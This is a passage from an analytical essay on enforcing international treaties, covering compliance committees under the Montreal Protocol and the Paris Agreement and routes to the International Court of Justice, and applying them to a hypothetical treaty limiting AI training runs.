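All of these depend on someone producing evidence about a particular state, which even good science may not provide. Scientists advising the Montreal parties can measure HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, in the atmosphere. Emissions inferred from those measurements exceed the emissions that can be accounted for on the ground by 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes. In 2025 one delegation wanted the next study to look closely at eastern China, where a discrepancy had begun around 2015. Others objected to naming a region, and the final decision left the reference out. A gap in the global total can't be attributed to any particular party, so the Committee has no case to open. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2025), a campaign group, notes that earlier unexpected emissions of the banned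 chemical CFC-11 had already led the parties to identify a range of weaknesses in the treaty's institutions.

### Publicity, votes and money

The Montreal Protocol's Committee names countries and gives their figures in its report, which anyone may request. The report omits anything a party supplied in confidence. Other parties can ask for the information behind a recommendation, but they must keep the confidential parts to themselves. This compromise allows some public pressure without exposing a company's trade data, but outsiders must largely trust the Committee's reading of evidence they cannot see.

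Publicity may also make governments less candid, and the Paris rules give them more protection from it. Only committee members, their alternates and secretariat officials may be present while the committee prepares and adopts a decision. The party concerned can see the draft findings and comment on them before they are final.

The Paris committee must try for consensus, but as a last resort, three quarters of the members present and voting can decide. If all twelve members vote, nine must agree, so four can block a decision. If only the quorum of ten is present and all ten vote, eight must agree, so three can block it. The Minamata committee has a similar fallback.

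Such a rule in the committee does not help if the conference above it requires consensus. In 2017, after the Aarhus committee found the European Union in breach, the EU would not agree to the usual endorsement of the finding, and the parties postponed the matter to their next session, in 2021. Consensus makes it harder for a state to dismiss a decision as the work of its rivals, but it can give the state under examination a veto.

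The Montreal Protocol's compliance procedure differs from most procedures modelled on it because it is linked to funding. Its Committee exchanges information with the Multilateral Fund, so a finding that a party lacks the capacity to comply can lead to a funded project. The Paris Agreement's committee has no fund, but it can help a party approach the climate finance bodies and, if the party consents, pass on a recommendation to them.

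The Fund also gives the Montreal parties leverage. Armenia's next instalment for reducing HFCs, for instance, depends on independent verification of how the first part of its programme went. But the Fund can help only as far as its budget allows. The treaty's technical panel estimated that it would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls this adequate, but it is a little over half of the lower estimate, so any party that falls behind in 2028 will be able to cite a lack of funding.

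### Why advice might change what a state does

A committee can also get results by asking for evidence, as happened with Armenia. Armenia wanted to raise its HFC baseline, the past level from which cuts are measured, by 56 percent, but it had little evidence to support the change. It belongs to a customs union and does not monitor trade with the other members, and its representative estimated that about 90 percent of purchases went through two online marketplaces based in Russia. When the Committee asked for better records, the environment ministry wrote to both companies. They could supply few figures or none, but in September 2025 both banned the sale of the controlled gases to Armenian buyers. The Committee still turned down the new baseline and suggested independent verification, which the Fund could pay for.

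Nobody had threatened Armenia, and Chayes and Chayes would recognise its case as one of incapacity. They also name ambiguity and time as common causes of breaches. A treaty may require changes that take years, and a state can miss a deadline while still making progress. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), they developed this into a theory of how treaties should respond to breaches. They argued that a government finds some excuses hard to sustain when it must repeatedly explain its conduct to other governments. It also depends on its good standing in many organisations, and a reputation for evasion in one may hurt it in others. They considered economic and military sanctions too costly and too unevenly applied to be the normal response to a breach.

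A committee can also help a ministry win support within its own government. A finance ministry may not fund a customs database that the environment ministry wants until an international committee sends a letter setting a deadline. The committee may also persuade other parties to keep their own promises in the meantime by showing them that someone is dealing with a party's failure to comply.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom could accept all of this about Armenia and still doubt that an advisory procedure would work under a treaty that required more of its parties.

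The Montreal Protocol does not clearly support either side. It required countries to give up entire families of industrial chemicals, yet its ordinary compliance procedure is mild. But Article 4 restricts trade in those chemicals with states outside the treaty, and the parties threatened North Korea with measures of this kind. The treaty's success cannot be credited to advice alone, because money and the threat of lost trade backed that advice.

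### When compliance pays

A simple inequality helps to locate the disagreement. A state complies when

C − A < V + pL

C is what the state loses by complying, including any advantage it could have gained by cheating, and A is the assistance it receives. V is the value of the other parties' continued cooperation, which the state would lose by breaking the treaty. The last term is the state's expected loss from being caught, which is the probability of detection, p, multiplied by the resulting loss, L.

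The first example is State A's missing report, with invented figures in millions of dollars a year. An office to collect the data would cost 12, and the reports State A gets from others are worth 5 to it. Everyone can see that its report is missing, so p is 1, and the embarrassment is as bad for it as losing 2. Complying costs 12 and is worth 7 (5 plus 2), so State A does not report. A grant of 6 lowers the cost to 6, which is less than 7, so State A reports.

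The other parties could in theory reach the same result by raising the penalty from 2 to more than 7, but only if State A can comply once it wants to.

Suppose that State A is hiding a military training run, and that giving it up would cost 1,000. The grant of 6 reduces this only to 994. If the other parties' cooperation is worth 300, the chance of detection is 30 percent and the loss if caught is 500, the right-hand side is 300 + 0.3 × 500 = 450. This is less than 994, so State A cheats. Tripling the chance of detection to 90 percent raises the right-hand side only to 750. To deter State A, the loss if caught would have to exceed about 770 at 90 percent detection, or about 2,300 at 30 percent.

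Even this overstates the deterrent, because it assumes that State A loses the others' cooperation whether or not they detect its violation. If they withdraw only after detecting it, V must also be multiplied by the probability of detection, and the deterrent at 30 percent falls to 0.3 × (300 + 500) = 240. Good verification therefore preserves the deterrent value of cooperation as well as making punishment more likely.

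A facilitative committee can raise A by directing money to a party, and can lower C by explaining what a rule requires. It may also raise p a little by comparing figures, and it adds some embarrassment to L. These effects are large enough to change the outcome in the first case but far too small to change it in the second. Chayes and Chayes think most real breaches resemble the first case. Downs and his co-authors suspect this is because governments mostly sign treaties in which the second case seldom arises.

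The prospect of a grant may also lead a state to exaggerate C. The Committee sees only the state's account of its difficulties, which is one reason to tie later payments to verification.

### Who joins in the first place

Governments also choose which treaties to join, which makes it hard to measure what any procedure achieves. Suppose that 45 of a treaty's 50 members follow its rules (90 percent), compared with 20 of the 50 states that stay out (40 percent). If 42 of the members would have followed the rules anyway, the treaty changed the conduct of three states, or 6 percent of its members. The rest of the 50-point gap exists because the states that joined were already more likely to follow the rules.

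The best-known argument over this concerns the International Monetary Fund. States that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions such as imports. In *International Law and State Behavior*, Beth Simmons (2000) found that states that had promised this were less likely to impose restrictions, even after allowing for their economic circumstances. Simmons took this as a sign that a legal commitment changes behaviour, largely because a government that breaks it damages its reputation.

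Jana von Stein (2005) returned to the question in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* The Fund had encouraged states to accept Article VIII once they were ready to do without restrictions, so signatories already differed from non-signatories, partly in ways no data set records. When von Stein modelled the decision to sign together with the behaviour afterwards, much of the apparent effect of signing disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They compared signatories with non-signatories that looked as similar as possible beforehand, and still found an effect. Their method can match states only on characteristics researchers can observe, while von Stein's relies on assumptions about unobserved differences.

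The selection problem takes a different form under the Montreal Protocol, because every state is among its 198 parties and there are no non-members to compare them with. To find out what the Committee adds, a researcher has to look at when each party accepted a particular obligation, or at what parties did before and after the Committee took up their cases. The Kigali Amendment on HFCs allows the first approach, since 29 parties had not yet ratified it in late 2025.

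## How a treaty dispute reaches the International Court of Justice

If State A has still not submitted a missing training report after a committee has asked for it and offered help, State B may want a binding ruling from the ICJ. This requires the consent of both states. They can give it by signing a special agreement about one dispute, by joining a treaty with an ICJ clause (an article that allows disputes about the treaty to go to the Court), or by making a general declaration that they accept the Court's authority.

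A state can also consent to the Court's jurisdiction after another state has sued it, but it can refuse. In September 2025 Mali filed a case accusing Algeria of destroying a Malian military drone. According to the NUS Centre for International Law's *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin* (2025), the Court sent the application to Algeria but did not enter it on its list of cases. The Court also gives advisory opinions, which are non-binding answers to legal questions from authorised UN bodies. These need no state's consent, but even prominent ones, such as the 2025 opinion on climate change, do not decide cases between states.

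### Four kinds of ICJ clause

The weakest kind of clause sends a dispute to the Court only if all the states involved consent in that particular case. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Chemical Weapons Convention both have clauses of this kind. Such a clause adds little, because willing states could go to the Court without it.

Other treaties let each party opt in to the Court's jurisdiction. Under Article 27 of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the 1992 treaty on protecting species and ecosystems, states in a dispute must first negotiate and may then seek mediation. A party may declare, when it joins or later, that it accepts arbitration, the Court or both for any dispute that remains unresolved. The ozone and climate conventions have similar clauses. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, publishes the declarations made under all three treaties, and very few of those declarations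 accept the Court.

| Convention | Parties | States that accept the Court | Pairs of states that could litigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone (1985) | 198 | Andorra, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | 10 |
| Biodiversity (1992) | 196 | Austria, Georgia, Latvia, the Netherlands | 6 |
| Climate (1992) | 198 | The Netherlands | 0 |

A party can use the clause only against another party that has also opted in, so the last column matters most. The ozone convention's 198 parties form about 19,500 pairs, and only ten of those pairs could use the clause. The Montreal Protocol relies on the same clause, and North Korea had not opted in, so no party could have used it to sue North Korea over its HCFCs. Under the climate convention, the Netherlands cannot sue or be sued at the Court, because the Solomon Islands accept only arbitration and Cuba insists on negotiation. If two parties have not accepted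 the same procedure, either can ask for conciliation, in which a commission recommends a solution that they must consider in good faith.

Only states can be parties to ICJ cases, so the EU cannot bring or defend one. In 1989 it declared that it could not accept the Court's jurisdiction under the ozone convention. The EU is the only signatory to have ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, so the Court could not yet hear a case under that treaty even if it contained the strongest ICJ clause.

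The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, reverses the default by giving the Court jurisdiction unless a party opts out. Under Article 63, either side can request arbitration if negotiation or other peaceful means fail to settle a dispute within a reasonable time. If they cannot agree on how to organise the arbitration within six months, either can go to the Court. A party can opt out of both steps by declaring that paragraph 2 of the article does not bind it.

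By October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* listed 95 signatories, including China, Russia and the EU but not the United States. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified the convention, and all three had opted out of the ICJ clause. It is not yet in force because it needs 40 ratifications, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*.

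Three early ratifications are a poor guide to what the other signatories will do. The UN Convention against Corruption, in force since 2005, has the same kind of clause, and most of its roughly 190 parties have not opted out. The default seems to matter a great deal, since governments that would never volunteer for the Court's jurisdiction may leave it in place if refusing it requires a decision. The United States and China, however, did opt out.

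A fourth kind of clause has no opt-out. Under Article IX of the 1948 Genocide Convention, any party to a dispute about the convention can take it to the Court. Several states, again including the United States and China, still refused automatic jurisdiction by attaching reservations when they joined. The Court has upheld such reservations, including Rwanda's in 2006. Drafters who want no exceptions must therefore forbid reservations as well. The 1956 Supplementary Convention on the Abolition of Slavery combines this kind of clause with a ban on reservations. The United States joined it in 1967, though it presumably saw little risk of being sued under it.

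### Optional clause declarations

A state can also accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance, for disputes of almost any kind, by making an optional clause declaration under Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute, its founding treaty. According to the International Court of Justice's *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory* (2022), a state that has made a declaration can in principle sue any other state that has made one, and agrees to appear if one of them sues it. In 2025 the United Nations reported that 74 of its 193 members had made such a declaration.

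Two parties to an AI treaty could use their optional clause declarations to bring a dispute to the ICJ even if the treaty had no ICJ clause, because the optional clause covers disputes about treaties. Many declarations exclude disputes that the states have agreed to settle by another method. In a dispute under the Council of Europe convention, the respondent state might therefore argue that Article 29, which calls for negotiation or other peaceful means of the parties' choice, keeps the case out of the Court.

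States can attach other exceptions. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, Canada's declaration excludes disputes over certain fisheries measures and allows Canada to change its exceptions with immediate effect. The system is reciprocal, so a state can also rely on its opponent's exceptions. France once excluded any matter that the French government itself considered domestic. When France sued Norway over unpaid loans, Norway invoked the French exception, and the Court dismissed the case in 1957.

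A new declaration can also take an opponent by surprise. Iran filed one on 26 June 2023, limited to disputes about state immunity, and sued Canada the next day.

### Showing that there is a dispute

Even with consent, the Court cannot hear a case unless a dispute existed when the applicant filed it. In April 2014, the Marshall Islands filed applications against nine nuclear-armed states, accusing them of failing to negotiate nuclear disarmament, which Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires of its parties. Only the cases against the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan went ahead, because only those three had made optional clause declarations and none of the other six consented.

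In *Marshall Islands v. United Kingdom* (2016), the Court held that a dispute exists only if the two states held opposing views and the respondent knew this or could not have failed to know it. Two months before suing, the Marshall Islands had told a conference in Mexico that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations. It had not singled out the United Kingdom or said what the British had done wrong, and the United Kingdom had not attended. The judges split eight to eight, and the President's casting vote ended the case.

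The Marshall Islands might have been able to establish a dispute by sending the United Kingdom a clear letter and then filing a new case, but it soon lost that chance. In 2017 the United Kingdom changed its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction to require six months' written notice of a claim. It also excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty joined the case.

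The Gambia was more careful before it sued Myanmar over the treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In October 2019 it sent Myanmar a diplomatic note accusing it of violating the Genocide Convention, and it filed its case a month later. The International Court of Justice (2022) accepted that a dispute existed, partly because such grave accusations called for a reply and Myanmar had sent none. State B should likewise write to State A before suing, identifying the missing report or suspected training run and naming the article it believes State A has broken.

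Some clauses also require the states to try other methods first. The Genocide Convention has no such condition, but the UN Convention against Torture requires negotiation, a request for arbitration and a six-month wait. Belgium asked Senegal for arbitration in June 2006, received no answer and sued in February 2009. The Court held that Belgium had met the conditions, so a state cannot block a case by ignoring the other state's requests. But the applicant must really try to negotiate. In 2011 the Court dismissed Georgia's case against Russia under the racial discrimination convention because Georgia had not tried to negotiate under that treaty.

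A six-month wait would be a serious drawback in a dispute over computing. The 100,000-chip data centre described earlier could perform about 8 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, nearly 800 times the limit on a training run in the MIRI agreement.

### Suing over a common obligation

State B may also have to show that it is entitled to bring a claim over State A's breach. When Belgium asked the Court to make Senegal prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of torture, Senegal objected that none of the alleged victims had been Belgian at the time of the crimes. In *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012), the Court held that Belgium could still bring the claim because all parties to the torture convention had a common interest in preventing torture and denying refuge to torturers. Any party could therefore ask the Court to make another stop a breach. Lawyers call obligations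 that each party owes to all the others *erga omnes partes*.

The Gambia relied on the same reasoning. Bangladesh had taken in hundreds of thousands of Rohingya refugees and had a more obvious grievance, but its reservation to Article IX was an obstacle to suing. In 2022 the Court held, by fifteen votes to one, that Bangladesh's situation did not prevent The Gambia from suing. The dissenter was Judge Xue Hanqin of China, who had also opposed this view of standing in the Belgian case. Judges do not represent their governments.

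On 19 November 2026 the Court held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. It also ordered reparation, which it had never before done at the request of a state that was not itself injured, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026). Myanmar must restore what the victims lost or, where that is impossible, compensate them. The Court refused The Gambia's request for an order granting citizenship to all Rohingya. Myanmar has two years to report on what it has restored and the compensation it proposes, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. Bajpai (2026), in *Standing Is Not Representation*, asks who speaks for the Rohingya in the compensation phase, since the right to sue does not make The Gambia their representative.

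These cases largely solve the problem Crawford identified, of obligations that are not owed primarily to any one state. If State A withheld its training report, State B could sue without proving that it had been harmed more than other states. Torture and genocide are unusually grave, though, and some judges might not accept that all parties share the same kind of interest in a duty to report computing figures. Australia did sue Japan over Antarctic whaling without claiming any special injury, but Japan did not contest its right to do so. The drafters of an AI treaty could remove the doubt by stating that every party has a legal interest in every other party's compliance.

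### Orders before judgment

Because a judgment takes years, the applicant can ask for provisional measures, binding orders that the Court may give before it decides the case. The applicant must show that the Court appears to have jurisdiction, that the rights it asserts are plausible, and that those rights could suffer irreparable harm before the judgment. It does not have to prove its claim at this stage.

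The Gambia obtained an order 73 days after filing. The judges unanimously told Myanmar to take all measures in its power to prevent genocidal acts and to report back within four months, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Court Orders Myanmar to Protect Rohingya from Genocide*. They also ordered it to preserve evidence. An equivalent order might require State A to pause a suspected training run and keep its computer logs.

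State A could reply that nothing irreparable was about to happen, because it could delete the model if it lost. A similar argument worked for Uruguay in *Pulp Mills*, Argentina's case over two factories on the river between the two countries. In 2006 the Court refused to stop construction. Argentina had not shown that the building work itself threatened irreparable damage, and Uruguay bore the risk of having to alter or remove the mills later. But deleting a model is less reliable than dismantling a factory, because someone may have kept a copy.

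The Court can act quickly. On 2 March 1999 Germany asked it to halt the execution in Arizona of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom American officials had not told of his right to consular help. The Court issued the order the next day, but Arizona executed LaGrand within hours. In its 2001 judgment in *LaGrand*, the Court held for the first time that such orders, called provisional measures, are legally binding.

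### Proving a technical breach

Once a case reaches the merits, the state that alleges a fact normally has to prove it. In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina and Uruguay submitted large quantities of conflicting data on water quality. Their scientists addressed the judges as members of the legal teams, so the other side could not cross-examine them. The Court remarked in its 2010 judgment that the scientists would have been more useful as expert witnesses.

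The Court then weighed the data itself and held that Argentina had not proved that the mill was harming the river. It rejected the argument that a precautionary approach to the environment shifted the burden of proof to Uruguay. But it found that Uruguay had failed to inform the joint river commission before authorising the mills, as a 1975 treaty required. Under an AI treaty, too, a procedural breach could easily be simpler to prove than a substantive one. State B could prove that a report never arrived by listing the reports that did, but it might need engineers and access to a data centre to prove that a training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

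Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma dissented in *Pulp Mills* because they thought the Court lacked the scientific knowledge to assess the evidence alone. The Court can appoint its own experts under Article 50 of its Statute, and both sides may question their reports. It has rarely used this power, although it appointed four experts to help assess the damages Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

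Concealment makes it harder for the applicant to prove its case. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and the United Kingdom could not investigate on Albanian territory. The Court held that a state in this position may rely more freely on inferences and circumstantial evidence. If State A refused to open a data centre, the judges could probably draw conclusions from its electricity use and chip purchases, but they would still need enough evidence to exclude reasonable doubt.

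In the genocide case, The Gambia relied partly on outside investigations. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) discusses the weight of reports by two UN bodies, as well as Myanmar's failure to cooperate. One of those bodies, the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), says in its case summary, *ICJ*, that the judges also heard three witnesses and an expert for The Gambia and one witness for Myanmar. If an AI treaty had its own inspectors, they could supply the Court with similar evidence.

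Even strong evidence may leave a state's purpose open to argument. The six dissenting judges had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they were not convinced that intent to destroy the Rohingya was the only reasonable explanation. State B would avoid much of this difficulty under the MIRI agreement, which includes a presumption about the purpose of unauthorised runs.

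### How long a case takes

An ICJ judgment is final and cannot be appealed, as Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) notes. It binds only the states in the case. The time needed to reach a judgment varies widely.

| Case | Filed | Decision on interim measures | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Iran* (Tehran hostages) | November 1979 | Granted after 16 days | 6 months |
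| *Nicaragua v. United States* | April 1984 | Granted after 31 days | 2 years 3 months |
| *LaGrand* | March 1999 | Granted after 1 day | 2 years 4 months |
| *Pulp Mills* | May 2006 | Refused after 70 days | Almost 4 years |
| *Belgium v. Senegal* | February 2009 | Refused after 98 days | 3 years 5 months |
| *Marshall Islands v. United Kingdom* | April 2014 | Not requested | 2 years 5 months, dismissed |
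| *The Gambia v. Myanmar* | November 2019 | Granted after 73 days | 7 years |

Separate objections to jurisdiction can add a year or more. Myanmar filed its objections in January 2021, and the Court took eighteen months to reject them, before the two sides had finished presenting the main facts. Iran took no part in the hostages case, and the Court finished it in six months. A ruling after seven years would come far too late to stop a training run, but it might still be soon enough to settle whether training and later refinement count as one run, if State A continued to apply its own reading every year.

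### If the losing state does not comply

Some states comply with the Court's judgments. In 2012 it ordered Senegal to submit Habré's case for prosecution without further delay if it did not extradite him. Senegal agreed with the African Union to set up a special court, which convicted him in 2016. The judgment gave the government a binding obligation and a reason to act promptly, but it was not the only cause, since a trial already had domestic and African support.

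Article 94 of the UN Charter requires every UN member to comply with the Court's judgments in cases to which it is a party. If a state does not comply, the other party may turn to the Security Council, which can recommend or decide on measures to enforce the judgment. The Council does not have to act, and any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

*Nicaragua v. United States* is the clearest example of this weakness. Nicaragua sued in April 1984 over American support for the Contra rebels and the mining of its harbours. A month later the International Court of Justice (1984) rejected an American request to drop the case and indicated provisional measures. After the Court confirmed its jurisdiction that November, the United States stopped taking part. The Court continued without it and held in June 1986 that the United States had used force unlawfully and owed reparation.

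The United States did not comply. In October 1986 eleven members of the Security Council supported a resolution calling for full compliance, but the United States vetoed it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but that rule does not mention Article 94. The General Assembly then called for compliance by 94 votes to 3, but its resolution was not binding. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government with better relations with Washington dropped the claim before the Court had fixed the compensation.

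Myanmar may be the next test. Its government called the genocide judgment unfair a day after it was issued, as AFP reported in *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). If Myanmar ignores the order, The Gambia can go to the Security Council, where China has a veto and has long resisted strong action against Myanmar. The judgment could still influence other governments' decisions on aid, trade and sanctions.

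### The United States and China

The United States has repeatedly withdrawn its consent after other states sued it. In October 1985, while Nicaragua's case was in progress, it gave notice that it was ending its optional clause declaration. In 2005, after losing cases to Germany and Mexico over foreign prisoners on death row, it left the protocol that let the Court hear disputes about consular rights. In 2018, after Iran and Palestine brought cases against it, it announced that it was ending a 1955 friendship treaty with Iran and leaving a similar protocol on diplomatic relations. Such withdrawals prevent later cases but generally do not stop one already before the Court.

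Even the old US declaration would have helped little under an AI treaty. It excluded disputes about treaties with many parties unless every party affected by the decision joined the case or the United States specially agreed. The Court therefore had to decide much of Nicaragua's claim under customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. ICJ judgments also have limited effect in American courts. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that the ICJ's decision in the Mexican case was not directly enforceable there without legislation from Congress.

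China has been more consistent. In 1972 the People's Republic told the UN that it did not recognise the declaration the previous Chinese government had made in 1946, and it has never made its own. It regularly excludes ICJ clauses when it joins treaties, and it has never been a party to a contested case at the Court, though it takes part in some advisory proceedings. It prefers to settle disputes between states through negotiation and mediation, and in 2025 it led the creation of the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong. China can still opt out of Article 63 when it ratifies the Cybercrime Convention, and its record suggests that it will.

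The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council with an optional clause declaration in force. Langrish cited this in *The United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter of the International Court* as evidence of British support for the Court, but the 2017 changes to the declaration show that this support has limits in disputes about nuclear weapons.

An AI treaty with an opt-out clause would probably leave the United States and China outside the Court's jurisdiction, but a treaty without one might keep them from joining. With an opt-out clause, other parties could still sue one another, including states that host large data centres for American or Chinese companies. If State A hosted one of these data centres, State B could ask the Court to order State A to report or stop a training run there, even if the company's home government had refused the Court's jurisdiction.

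## What happens when both routes are open

A compliance committee may already be looking into State A's missing report when State B could also take State A to the ICJ. Treaties often deal with this overlap in a single sentence. The Montreal Protocol's compliance procedure, for example, applies "without prejudice to the operation of the settlement of disputes procedure" in the 1985 ozone convention, the Protocol's parent treaty. "Without prejudice" means that using one process leaves everyone's rights under the other unchanged, so a party can complain to the committee and keep whatever right it has to sue. The procedure also allows the Meeting of the Parties to make interim recommendations while dispute settlement is under way, so its drafters evidently expected that both might run at the same time.

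The Paris Agreement's rules separate the two routes by restricting the compliance committee. Under the UNFCCC text, the committee shall "neither function as an enforcement or dispute settlement mechanism" nor impose penalties. Because it may not settle disputes, it is unlikely to take them away from a court.

Neither formula specifies whether State B must go to the committee first, or how judges should treat the committee's conclusions. The most useful guide is the 1965 International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination (CERD). It has both a committee of independent experts and an ICJ clause, and in three cases states have disputed how the two relate.

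### Whether the committee comes first

Article 22 of CERD lets either side take a dispute to the Court if it is "not settled by negotiation or by the procedures expressly provided for" in the convention. Those procedures begin when one state complains to the committee about another, which has three months to reply. If the two have not settled the matter within six months, either can send it back to the committee, whose chair appoints a conciliation commission. The commission recommends a solution, and the states have three months to accept or refuse it.

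Georgia sued Russia on 12 August 2008, during the war between them, and argued that Article 22 did not oblige it to try other means first. The Court dismissed the case in April 2011 by ten votes to six, as *UN World Court rules it has no jurisdiction to decide Georgian claim* (2011) reported. It held that Article 22 sets conditions for bringing a case. According to Civil.ge, a Georgian news site, the judges found that Georgia had neither negotiated with Russia specifically about racial discrimination nor used the convention's other procedures. Protests and accusations do not count as negotiation. A state must make a genuine attempt to discuss the dispute with a view to resolving it, and the discussion must concern the treaty's subject. Since Georgia had met neither condition, the Court did not have to decide whether a state must meet both.

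The Court had to decide this question in Ukraine's case against Russia. In September 2014 Ukraine wrote to Russia about the treatment of Crimean Tatars and ethnic Ukrainians in Crimea, listed the measures it objected to and proposed talks. Russia twice answered Ukraine's requests for a meeting only after the proposed date had passed. The two sides held three rounds of talks in Minsk between April 2015 and December 2016. Ukraine sued in January 2017 without going to the committee.

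Russia argued that Article 22 required both negotiation and the committee's procedure, but the International Court of Justice (2019) rejected this objection by fifteen votes to one. The Court accepted that "or" after a "not" can mean either that one step is enough or that both are required, and relied instead on the purpose of the two steps. Both aim at a settlement by agreement, so requiring both would make a state that had already negotiated in vain start again under the committee. The convention also requires its parties to eliminate racial discrimination "without delay", which a second compulsory step would make harder.

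*Separate opinion of Judge Tomka* supported the result but argued that Article 22 logically required both steps. The argument is fairly strong, because the 2011 judgment had already established that a dispute is "not settled" by a procedure only after someone has tried it. If neither step has settled a dispute in that sense, both must have been tried. Tomka still let Ukraine proceed because sending it back to the committee would have been excessively formalistic in the circumstances.

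Going straight to the Court also spared Ukraine from first having to exhaust the remedies available in Russian courts, as the committee normally expects complainants to do. Russia argued that the same rule applied at the Court, but the judges unanimously held that it did not, because Ukraine was challenging a pattern of conduct rather than taking up individual citizens' cases. Even so, the final judgment came only in January 2024. The Court found that Russia had violated CERD in its handling of Ukrainian-language schooling in Crimea, and rejected Ukraine's other claims under that convention.

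The 2019 ruling interprets one clause, and drafters can choose a different order of steps. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 8 November 2019* (2019) also covers Ukraine's claim under a convention on terrorist financing. That convention's ICJ clause, like the torture convention's, requires states to seek arbitration first. The ozone convention's dispute clause begins with negotiation and does not mention the Montreal committee, so a party that had the right to sue would not have to go to the committee first.

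The Court's reasoning might not extend to a committee with strong investigative powers. The Court treated the CERD committee as a place for further negotiation, but a body that inspects sites or audits data does more than that. If a treaty required states to exhaust its "procedures" before suing, a respondent could argue that negotiation was no substitute for such an investigation.

### Two proceedings at once

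In June 2017 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) broke off relations with Qatar, barred Qataris from entering and gave those already there 14 days to leave. Qatar took the matter to the CERD committee and, three months later, to the International Court of Justice, whose *Application of the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms* (2021) gives the dates of both proceedings.

| Date | At the committee | At the Court |
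|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2018 | Qatar complains | |
| 11 June 2018 | | Qatar sues and requests provisional measures |
| 23 July 2018 | | The Court orders the UAE to reunite separated families and to let Qatari students finish their studies or collect their records |
| 29 November 2018 | The UAE asks the committee to dismiss the complaint | |
| 22 March 2019 | | The UAE requests provisional measures against Qatar |
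| 14 June 2019 | | The Court refuses the UAE's request |
| 27 August 2019 | The committee accepts the complaint | |
| 1 March 2020 | A conciliation commission takes office | |
| 4 February 2021 | | The Court dismisses Qatar's case |

In March 2019, the UAE asked the Court to order several measures, including that Qatar withdraw its complaint from the committee. The Court refused that request because it did not concern a plausible right under the convention (International Court of Justice, 2019). According to the Court's summary of the order, the judges again left open whether choosing one route, or already having a case pending, might bar a state from using the other (International Court of Justice, 2019). The 2021 judgment did not settle this question because the Court dismissed the case on a different ground.

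Both proceedings ran together for almost three years, but no ruling prevents another respondent from raising the same objection. A treaty could avoid the argument by expressly permitting parallel use, or by requiring the committee to pause when an ICJ case begins.

Qatar had a good reason to use both routes. The Court ordered provisional measures 42 days after Qatar sued, while the committee took more than 17 months just to decide that it could hear the complaint. But the Court's order lapsed when the Court dismissed the case, leaving only the committee's procedure. That procedure ended too, after relations between the two countries improved in 2021 and Qatar asked the conciliation commission to suspend its work.

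### When the committee and the Court disagree

Both bodies had to decide whether CERD covered the UAE's measures. The convention prohibits discrimination based on "national or ethnic origin", and the UAE had singled people out by their current nationality. In a 2004 general recommendation, the committee had concluded that treating people differently because of their citizenship is discrimination unless the difference serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate to it. The committee relied on this view when it accepted Qatar's complaint.

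The Court held, by eleven votes to six, that "national origin" does not include current nationality. People can change their nationality but not their origin, and the convention expressly excludes distinctions between citizens and non-citizens from its scope. Its drafting records supported the same reading. Yves Daudet, the judge Qatar had appointed for the case, voted with the majority.

The Court had been more deferential to an expert committee in 2010, in a case about the Democratic Republic of the Congo's expulsion of a Guinean businessman. It held that it should "ascribe great weight" to the UN Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the treaty that committee supervises, though it did not have to follow that interpretation. In Qatar's case, the Court recalled both points and said it had "carefully considered" the CERD committee's position, but it reached its own conclusion using the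 ordinary rules for interpreting treaties.

Neither body decided whether the UAE had discriminated against anyone. The judgment binds only Qatar and the UAE, so the committee can keep applying its broader interpretation to other parties. The committee might therefore criticize a government for violating the convention by expelling everyone of one nationality, while a state that sued over the same expulsion at the Court would probably lose. This is untidy, but if the committee had to adopt the Court's view, victims would lose the one body that will consider their treatment.

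The parties can reduce the risk of such a conflict by agreeing on the meaning of a disputed term themselves. Under the general law of treaties, judges must take into account any later agreement between the parties on interpretation. The UAE stressed that the CERD committee's opinions were not such an agreement. A decision of a Conference of the Parties can be one if it expresses the parties' agreement, and it is much harder to dispute in court if every party has accepted it. In its 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling, the Court held that resolutions Japan had not supported were not such an agreement.

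### From non-compliance to a breach of law

A committee's finding of non-compliance does not legally establish a breach, although the same facts may well prove one. When the limit is numerical, the parties may have little left to dispute. For example, Israel's own figures showed that it had exceeded its HCFC limit, and a court would probably not need much more evidence.

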